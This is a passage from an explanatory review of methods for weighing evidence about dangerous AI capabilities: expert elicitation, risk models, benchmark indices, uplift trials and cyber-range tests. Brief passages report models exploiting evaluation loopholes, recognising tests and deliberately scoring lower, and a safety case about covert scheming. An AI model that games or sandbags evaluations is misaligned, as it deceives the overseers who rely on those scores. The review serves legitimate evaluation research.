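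| Get past a web firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the result as a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models of early 2025 and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that saturates Cybench. The panel's five final answers for the hardest puzzle were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, so the second range describes an average and includes none of the individual answers.

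Solving the hardest puzzle raised Group A's estimate by 47 percentage points and Group B's by 13. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that the puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones. Discussion brought estimates closer within each group but not between the groups, and by the last puzzle the members of each group were within 5 points of each other. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. The panel may therefore have provided closer to two independent opinions than five.

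The procedure had other weaknesses. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some experts felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. It was unclear whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once. A puzzle can also take a long time because it is tedious, which may be why the estimates did not rise between the 42-minute puzzle and the two-hour one. The scale has a ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra, which built working attacks on a hardened browser, is presumably beyond it.

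Still, the exercise narrowed a vague disagreement about "significant" help to a question researchers could investigate, which is whether skill at hacking puzzles carries over to making malware. More puzzles wouldn't settle it, as Murray and colleagues point out, but a trial in which people attempt something close to the real task might.

### From one probability to a year's damage

The workshop covered one step of one attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating the damage from whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

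The modellers first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their example lists allow 560 combinations, which they narrowed down based on past attacks, plausibility and the ways AI might help. They then break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They further divide the probability of success into a chain of steps.

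The third step is to estimate every factor without AI, using incident records and case studies. To check this step, the researchers gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

The malware probability from the workshop shows how the calculation works, with invented figures for the rest of the attack. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, phishing works 30% of the time, malware 25% of the time, and a group that gets that far reaches its goal 40% of the time. A successful attack does $10 million of damage. The expected damage in a year is:

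20 × 5 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 × $10 million = $30 million

The fourth step is to choose an indicator for each factor that AI might change. For the malware step, this could be Cybench. In the fifth step, experts make two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for about five levels of performance on that benchmark. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The December instructions are clearer than the workshop's because they define "can solve" as succeeding at a task more than nine times out of ten.

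If the experts gave the workshop's answers for the hardest puzzle, the malware probability would rise to 58% and the expected damage to about $70 million. Using only Group A's average would give $86 million, and using only Group B's would give $46 million. If AI also let each group of attackers make ten attempts a year instead of five, the expected damage would double. A probability of 25% can rise at most fourfold, but the number of attempts has no such limit. That may be why the nine experts in the full study disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

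The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's range for each factor. For a quantity such as damage, the mean of the curve is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A curve that runs from $1 million to $39 million and peaks at $5 million therefore has a mean of $10 million, twice the expert's best guess. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. The modellers can then use the distribution of results to estimate, for example, the probability that damage exceeds $50 million.

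In the example, three-fifths of the runs would use someone from Group A. If the experts' individual ranges were narrow, the results would cluster around $46 million and $86 million, with few near the $70 million average. Although the calculation is explicit, whoever invites the experts still influences the answer. Replacing one member of Group A with another sceptic, for example, would lower the average to about $62 million.

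#### How the method combines indicators

Multiplying the steps of an attack is a graded version of "all must pass". If phishing never worked, better malware would add no danger, so the weight of a malware test depends on the rest of the chain. Where attackers have several independent routes, the method uses a graded version of "any one triggers":

chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

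If the chance of getting in is 30% by phishing and 20% through a software flaw, the chance of getting in by at least one of them is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

Each factor, however, depends on only one benchmark. Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive evidence, but leave them out because they are expensive and become obsolete with each new model. Using two benchmarks with five levels each for the same factor would mean estimating 25 combinations instead of five levels. The method can therefore show how much a Cybench result should count, but not how to weigh it against a conflicting red-team finding, which is the problem capability evaluators face.

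In the nine cyber models, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios, and a system that saturated the benchmarks would raise it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that critics can identify which estimates they dispute.

### Language models as simulated experts

One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine cyber risk models. Language models playing the role of experts produced the estimates for the other eight.

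The researchers wrote detailed profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each profile, the language model first analyses the benchmark task and what a system that solved it could do. It then proposes a range, checks it for over- and underconfidence, and gives an estimate with reasons. The researchers average the five estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that this method makes elicitation cheap enough to use widely and easy to repeat and audit.

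The simulated experts passed several tests of coherence, though these tests don't show whether their estimates were accurate. They gave higher estimates for harder benchmark tasks and responded sensibly when the researchers strengthened the attacker or the defender. When two benchmarks measured similar skills, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

The simulated experts also agreed closely with only one of the workshop's two groups. Like Group B, they expected less from a model that saturated Cybench because the benchmark contains only capture-the-flag puzzles. In the full study, their probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates for quantities and total risk were lower, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. They were also more certain than the humans. A company that replaced its panel with simulated experts would therefore get lower and more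 confident estimates for the most capable models, where an underestimate would matter most. Nobody knows whether the humans or the simulations were closer to the truth.

Five profiles of one language model also share the same training, so they are not independent experts. And it is circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that more capable models may recognise an evaluation and bias their answers. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who were interested in simulated panels but wanted much more validation.

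### Why the totals are hard to trust

Many of the other difficulties that Jackson and colleagues list concern the risk models themselves. Most models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose modellers think each step of an attack is equally likely to have a success probability of 0.2 or 0.8. If the two steps of a two-step attack are unrelated, the expected chance of completing both is 0.25. If both depend on the same skill, so that their probabilities are either both high or both low, it is 0.34. With six steps, the figures are 0.016 and 0.131, so assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of about eight.

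The December simulation avoids part of this error by taking all the values in a run from one expert, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others. It still treats that expert's uncertainties about different steps as unrelated. To include those relationships, experts would have to estimate them too, and ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of these models, one of the modellers doubts that the benefit would outweigh the extra work.

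Fewer and broader questions would avoid much of this. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 biology and biosecurity experts directly estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase amounts to about 1,200 more expected deaths a year. But a single estimate for a whole chain of events doesn't show how an expert reached it, and two experts who both answer 1.5% may be imagining different attacks.

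Risk models also cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that many effectively give lower bounds on risk. Such an estimate is a reason to act if it exceeds a company's limit, but falling below the limit doesn't show that the AI model is safe. Risk models are also mostly static, while defenders and attackers adapt to each other. Even the baseline risk without AI is getting harder to establish, because criminals increasingly use AI in ways that incident records don't show.

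The most serious problem is that nobody can check the totals against the catastrophes they are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of a model instead. For example, an uplift trial could measure how often people succeed at a task close to the malware step. Its result could replace the experts' estimates for that step and might show whether Group A or Group B was closer, but the rest of the model would remain untested.

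A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of severe reactor accidents, and drew so much criticism that the commission partly rejected it in 1979. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that even this imperfect attempt made safety claims auditable, because reviewers could challenge particular data and assumptions. But reactor engineers could list most of the parts that might fail, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose AI system.

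### One ability from many benchmarks

Composite scores don't require anyone to estimate harm. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

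expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise around that point as ability increases. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. A benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it, and a model counts as able if it does well on hard benchmarks. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

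A benchmark loses influence on the index as it saturates, so nobody has to decide when to drop it. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, for example, one more point of ability raises a model's expected score by about 5 percentage points when the model is at 50%, but by only 0.6 percentage points when it is at 97%. The index can also compare models that never took the same tests.

Anthropic's version also infers a single ability from many benchmarks, and the company used it as evidence about the pace of AI research. Anyone with the scores and the code can recalculate such an index, so a company can't quietly change a weight after seeing a result, though it can still choose which benchmarks to include.

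However, the weights come entirely from the benchmark scores and contain no information about harm. Suppose a test of laboratory troubleshooting predicts very well whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, but has little to do with mathematics, coding and the other skills in the index. The formula would treat the test as a shallow or noisy measure of general ability and give it little influence. Two models could score 150, one because of its mathematics and the other because of its virology, and the index would not show which was more dangerous. Such an index can help a company notice that a new model is much more capable and needs closer testing, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has crossed a particular threshold.

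Adding dimensions would only partly help. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a version with four abilities instead of one, which could distinguish a model that is good at mathematics from one that is good at virology. Somebody would still have to decide how much each ability matters for a given danger, because benchmark scores can't determine that either.

Equal distances on the index also may not represent equal improvements in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden acceleration in AI progress. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, since the modelling assumptions determine what counts as an equal step. A rise from 150 to 160 on the index need not be the same improvement in research ability as a rise from 140 to 150. This matters for a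 threshold defined as a doubling of the pace of progress, because stretching the upper part of the scale could make steady progress look like acceleration without changing how the models rank.

### A dashboard with an adjustable weight

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard in September 2026 that rates 18 models on these risks using 19 benchmarks. They reword the benchmark questions and place them in simulated workplaces, so that models can't rely on memorised answers. Each model gets a safety score, s, out of 100. The dashboard combines it with the model's general capability, c, taken from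 an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher score is better. Users set the weight w with a slider that runs from 0, where only the model's behaviour counts, to 1, where only its lack of capability counts.

Suppose model A behaves well and is fairly capable (s = 90, c = 60), while model B behaves worse but is much less capable (s = 60, c = 20).

| w | Model A | Model B | Rated safer |
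|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | A |
| 0.2 | 77 | 64 | A |
| 0.37 | 67 | 67 | About equal |
| 0.5 | 60 | 69 | B |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | B |

The scores are equal when 1.5^(1−w) = 2^w, which gives a w of about 0.37. A ranks as safer below that value and B above it. The benchmarks can't show whether w should be above or below 0.37, because they don't measure how much harm either model would cause.

The type of average matters too. At a weight of 0.4, this formula puts B ahead by 67 to 65, while an ordinary weighted average would put A ahead by 70 to 68. More fundamentally, the formula penalises a model heavily if it is either badly behaved or capable. At a weight of 0.5, a perfectly behaved model with a capability of 95 scores 22, while a weak model with a safety score of 25 and a capability of 20 scores 45. That makes sense if attackers are expected to steal well-behaved models or get around their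 safeguards. If harm instead requires a model to be both capable and badly behaved, it would be better to multiply the two dangers, (100 − s) × c. This gives model A 600 and model B 800, which ranks A as safer and leaves no slider to adjust.

Users can also score models by their worst result on each question instead of their average, which lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 49. The controls let users check whether a ranking depends on such choices, which they couldn't do with a single published number.

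Users can't adjust other choices with a slider, such as which benchmarks provide the clearest evidence for each risk. The team made those choices, and Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable experts may disagree with them. Showing the weights also doesn't ensure that people understand the result. In a survey, 20 of 21 users said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

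### Keeping the scores separate

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, argue that some scores should not be merged. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, and measured how much hazardous knowledge each model has, how well it resists five rounds of escalating requests (its defence), and how usable its harmful answers are when it complies. They report these measures as a profile, together with how often the model fails to comply, because the measures have different units and directions. Knowledge is on a scale from item response theory and defence is a score out of 100, and more knowledge means more danger whereas better defence means less.

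The objection about units is weaker than it looks, because standardising the scores removes the units and a minus sign fixes the direction, though neither step determines how much extra defence makes up for a given amount of extra knowledge. A better reason not to add these scores is that they describe successive stages of misuse. Jin and colleagues multiply two of their measures, the rate of compliance and the severity of the resulting answers, to get an expected harm. A model that complies 10% of the time with a severity of 60 scores 6, and one that complies 60% of the time with a severity of 40 scores 24. They caution that this is a true expectation only if the severity scale is linear and its four components deserve equal weight.

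A profile makes each measurement easier to check, but leaves the reader to combine them. No weights are needed if one model is more dangerous on every measure, but that will be uncommon here. The three measures correlate positively, at 0.33 to 0.56, so models that look more dangerous on hazardous knowledge tend to look safer on defences. If the scores follow a bell curve, one model would be more dangerous on all three measures in only about 11% to 24% of randomly chosen pairs. For the rest, a regulator who wants to know which model is more dangerous has to weigh the measures, and without a rule that means holistic judgment.

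An "any one triggers" rule sets a separate limit for each measure, so a regulator doesn't have to trade one against another. But limits require scores that are accurate in absolute terms. The AI judge in FUSE ranked models' defences much as three human experts did, but its scores were 23.8 points higher on average. If the minimum defence score were 80, a model that the experts would rate at 60 could get about 84 from the judge and pass.

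## Checks of the indicators and the experts against measured outcomes

In FUSE, the human experts' ratings suggested that the AI judge was too generous, but nothing in the comparison could show whether the experts were too strict. To call anyone's weights wrong, researchers have to measure the danger, or part of it, separately from the tests and the opinions. A few studies have done this in part. None of the outcomes they measured is a catastrophe, or even a real attack, so each stands in for something worse:

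| Study | Measured outcome | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | Whether novices completed the steps for making a harmless virus | A novice making a dangerous one |
| Survey on biological risk, 2025 | When a model matched leading virologists on a test | Experts' ability to foresee growing danger |
| Trial with software developers, 2025 | Time spent on programming tasks | The effect of AI on the pace of research |
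| Simulated company network, 2026 | Whether a model could take it over | An attack on a real company |

### Novices in a real laboratory

The invented company had no time for an uplift trial. The largest public one took eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, but nobody gave them protocols or told them which supplies to pick.

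The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
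| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group completed the core tasks slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only nine people finished all three tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In the internet group, only 6.6% succeeded. At that rate, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

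Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step, and the group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. That time saving was statistically significant, but the group's higher success rate in cell culture was significant only among regular attenders. The pooled estimate across all five tasks in the trial gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with a typical task. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. It therefore deserves less trust than the planned comparison.

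Even a much larger trial would not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold for helping novices. If AI really multiplied the completion rate for the core tasks by 1.42, about 9% of novices would complete them instead of 6.6%, and no company's policy specifies whether that increase counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while the internet group, which didn't have them, became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, which a novice may not notice. An evaluator who judges a model's answers without watching anyone use them could overestimate how much the model helps, as the internet group did.

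The trial may have overstated the danger, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and more practised users might have got more out of the models, so the trial may also have understated the danger. Heavier use alone didn't seem to be enough, since it did not predict success at cell culture.

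### What forecasters and a benchmark had suggested

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The last column divides one median by the other.

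| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Although the trial was too small to show whether AI helped, its results contradict these forecasts. If 27% of novices with AI could complete the tasks, the chance that four or fewer of 77 would do so is about one in a million. If 16% could, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance is about 0.4%.

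Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst. This is true of the forecast success rates, since the virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, with or without AI. But uplift is about what AI adds, and the virologists did no worse at predicting that. Their medians imply a gain of 10 percentage points, against the superforecasters' 8, and a ratio of 1.3, which is closer than the superforecasters' ratio to both the raw result and the pooled estimate. Virologists working as red-teamers might therefore rank a company's models reasonably well even if they overestimate the danger of each one. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between groups are noisy.

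Results on a benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, had also indicated more danger than the trial found. In the Institute's earlier survey, experts raised their estimate of the annual epidemic risk to 1.5% for the case where a model matched top virologists on that test. Most of them expected no model to do so until after 2030. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

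Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3 and several of its rivals, so the trial can help show roughly how much weight the experts gave the virology test and whether it was too much. In their later survey, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial and estimate the risk of an outbreak in 2028 for different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. On that scale, the 1.5% risk that the earlier experts attached to the virology test corresponds to well over half of novices succeeding, compared with 5.2% in the actual trial.

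This is the closest thing to direct evidence that experts have given an AI benchmark too much weight. However, it compares medians from two different panels, and the second panel's definition of an outbreak also included economic damage. The earlier experts may also have been thinking of trained scientists, whom the trial didn't test. A model that matches leading virologists might help such people more than it helps novices. The earlier experts gave a slightly lower risk, 1.25%, for a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus than they gave for the test score. It would be odd to find the score more alarming than the ability it is supposed to indicate, unless they thought it also indicated a risk from other attackers.

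Experts made two errors that had opposite effects on their estimates of risk. They thought models would take much longer than they did to pass the virology test, and they overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Someone who made both errors could have reached a reasonable estimate of the risk in 2028. Correcting only the first, by pointing out that models had passed the test years early, would then have made the estimate worse.

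Most forecasters changed their estimates little, if at all, after learning the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision is defensible because one imprecise trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about the models of 2028. The experts in the earlier survey also expected safeguards to affect the risk about as much as the models' ability. They thought the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

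The forecasters expected 7% of participants with AI access to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of this size using the models of late 2026. The team exercises that Anthropic cites for its newer models ended in written plans, so they can't show whether hands-on work still stops most novices. The forecast of slow improvement is weak reassurance, given how early AI models passed the virology test.

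### Developers who felt faster than they were

Anthropic's verdict on automated research relied most on what staff thought of the model after working with it. A 2025 trial by METR tested a similar kind of impression. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, with AI use allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 40% longer, according to one participant's account on domenic.me. Both the developers and outside experts had predicted a speed-up, and the developers still believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

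The developers thus thought a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 with it, when it had actually taken 119, about 1.5 times as long as they thought. If Anthropic's staff misjudged by the same proportion when they reported a fourfold productivity gain, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold. An error of this size can reverse the sign of a small effect, but it would still leave Anthropic's staff with a large gain.

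Developers' impressions would still be useful if their bias were steady. If developers always overestimated a model's help by half, a company could still learn from their impressions which of two models helped more, and could correct their estimates once it had measured the bias. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer tools to find out whether the bias is steady.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers. Ten who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were 4% faster. But METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many more developers than before declined to take part if it meant working without AI. If, for example, AI saved half of all developers 40% of their time and the other half 5%, the average saving would be 22.5%, but a trial that three-quarters of the first half declined to join would find a saving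 of only 12%. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

The tools' usefulness had therefore made that usefulness harder to measure. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it tried to check its staff's impressions, since engineers who rely on Claude all day might refuse to work without it for an experiment.

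Both trials measured time on separate tasks rather than the pace of AI research. They also concerned speed, whereas the staff impression Anthropic relied on most was that the model couldn't replace them. Nobody has compared that kind of judgment with an outcome. METR's result is a reason to discount staff estimates of a speed-up, but a weaker reason to doubt their other reports.

### A simulated company network

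Cybersecurity offers the best check on an actual decision that a model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level in September 2026 and gave its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating in November. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for both models on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into and take over by itself.

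AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ranges and no route deliberately left open. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | OpenAI's rating | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
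|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists those conditions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated controls but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could get in from outside or avoid detection, or what the public can do with the released versions.

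The task may also have been harder because the models had no internet access and because the small network, with no cloud systems or real users, offered fewer ways to break in. AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Turning off the safeguards was the right way to check OpenAI's verdict, because the threshold is about ability. AISI says its results support the Critical rating, particularly the condition that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. These results add to OpenAI's published evidence for the first Astra, which mostly concerned the other condition, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws.

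The results on the range also match OpenAI's ratings, since Sol, the only model that failed, was the one with the lower rating. With only three models, this is weak evidence. If the ratings were unrelated to performance on the range, the one model that failed would still have been the lower-rated one a third of the time. AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. The check on GPT-6.2 Astra may not have been independent, because AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI published its rating, and OpenAI may already have known the result. For the first Astra, OpenAI announced its verdict three months before AISI published.

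Agreement on these models is also little evidence of how well evaluators weigh weaker indicators. OpenAI already had working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system when it reached its verdict, so it hardly needed to weigh one score against another.

A model can score well on tests of separate skills and still usually fail at a whole attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, according to the institute, but on AISI's earlier range it took over a small, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts. That attack had 32 steps. If each step had the same chance of success and the model got no second tries, finishing 30% of the time would require about 96% reliability per step. At 99% per step, the model would finish 72% of the time. An improvement that would hardly show in a test of single steps can therefore more than double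 the success rate for the whole attack.

### How an indicator's meaning changes between models

Zero Energy saturated on its first use, at least as a count of successes. A formula that recorded only whether a model took over the network would give the two Astra models the same score, although the newer one was almost three times as fast and cost less than half as much, comparing medians. A harder test can also show differences between models. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

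Contamination, in which a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, raises the model's score without raising its ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. But a company that had learned from older, uncontaminated models how ExploitBench scores relate to skill would have credited GPT-6 Astra with far more skill than the second test showed.

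Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out what a model can do, has the opposite effect. Testers who give every model the same tools and time may see nearly all that a simple older model can do, but much less of what a newer model can do if it is able to work for days. Scores then understate the newer model's abilities by more, so a weight fitted to older models underestimates its danger.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which raises their scores, and tell tests from real use, which may lower them. Suppose a model would normally score 80 but recognises half the questions as a test and deliberately scores 20 on those. Its average falls to 50, below a threshold of 60 that it would otherwise have passed. An older model with the same average would have been less capable than this one.

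The correct weight of an indicator can change even if the test itself is unchanged and still accurate. Suppose a novice succeeds only if the model supplies both correct knowledge and usable guidance at the bench, and the chance of success is the product of the two chances. If guidance works 10% of the time, a model that raises the chance of correct knowledge from 50% to 90% adds 4 percentage points to the novice's chance of success. If a later generation's guidance works 80% of the time, the same rise in knowledge adds 32 points, so the knowledge test should get eight times the weight.

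The 2025 laboratory trial could mislead a company that fitted its weights to the results. The company would give a virology test almost no weight, because models that did very well on such tests made no detectable difference to novices. But if a lack of good guidance at the bench held the novices back, and newer models are better at giving it, the company would be discounting the test just as it became informative.

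To keep the weights current, researchers would have to measure outcomes again for each new generation of models. Participants spent nearly 23,000 hours on the laboratory trial, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before it finished. Because participants could switch between models, the trial produced one result for the whole group of models instead of one for each.

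## How a lens-model study of capability evaluators would work

No published study appears to have estimated how much weight people who evaluate AI capabilities give to each indicator. The closest studies examine AI judges. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the full lens model equation to language models that guessed, for example, whether a review was truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although this sign had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.03). They ignored the most informative sign, the use of first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of −0.33 with truthfulness. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to compare the weights of language models with those of organisations.

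Human reviewers have tried to weigh AI safety evidence explicitly. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Two of them asked whether each body of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They valued the exercise but found its outputs "not directly useful", and the team gave no point estimates in its main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right ability, rather than how to combine the results. A lens-model study would show only how evaluators use the evidence they are given, so it would not settle those disputes.

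### Why past decisions can't replace a study

Working out the weights from published system cards would take less work, but the cards rarely explain how the evidence led to the verdict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires at minimum the conclusion and a brief description of its effect on the company's decisions. The verdicts also come from groups, so researchers can't use them to work out any one reviewer's weights.

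The larger obstacle is the small number of decisions. The uncertainty in a captured weight is:

standard error = √[(1 − Rs²) / ((n − k − 1)(1 − Rj²))]

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number of indicators, and Rj measures how well the other indicators predict indicator j. If every pair of indicators correlates at r, then 1 − Rj² equals (1 − r)(1 + (k − 1)r) / (1 + (k − 2)r). The table assumes five indicators and a consistency of 0.8. Its third column gives each indicator's standardised weight for an evaluator who weighs all five equally.

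| Cases | Correlation between indicators | True weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 profiles | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 80 profiles | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 80 profiles | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 12 real decisions | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value. With 80 uncorrelated profiles, the estimate of a true weight of 0.36 would therefore usually fall between about 0.22 and 0.50. With 12 real decisions, the estimate of a true weight of 0.17 could fall anywhere between about −0.8 and 1.2.

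With only twelve decisions, evaluators would also look more consistent than they are, because a regression with five indicators can fit a lot of chance patterns in so few cases. A true consistency of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.90, and even random ratings would produce a consistency of about 0.67.

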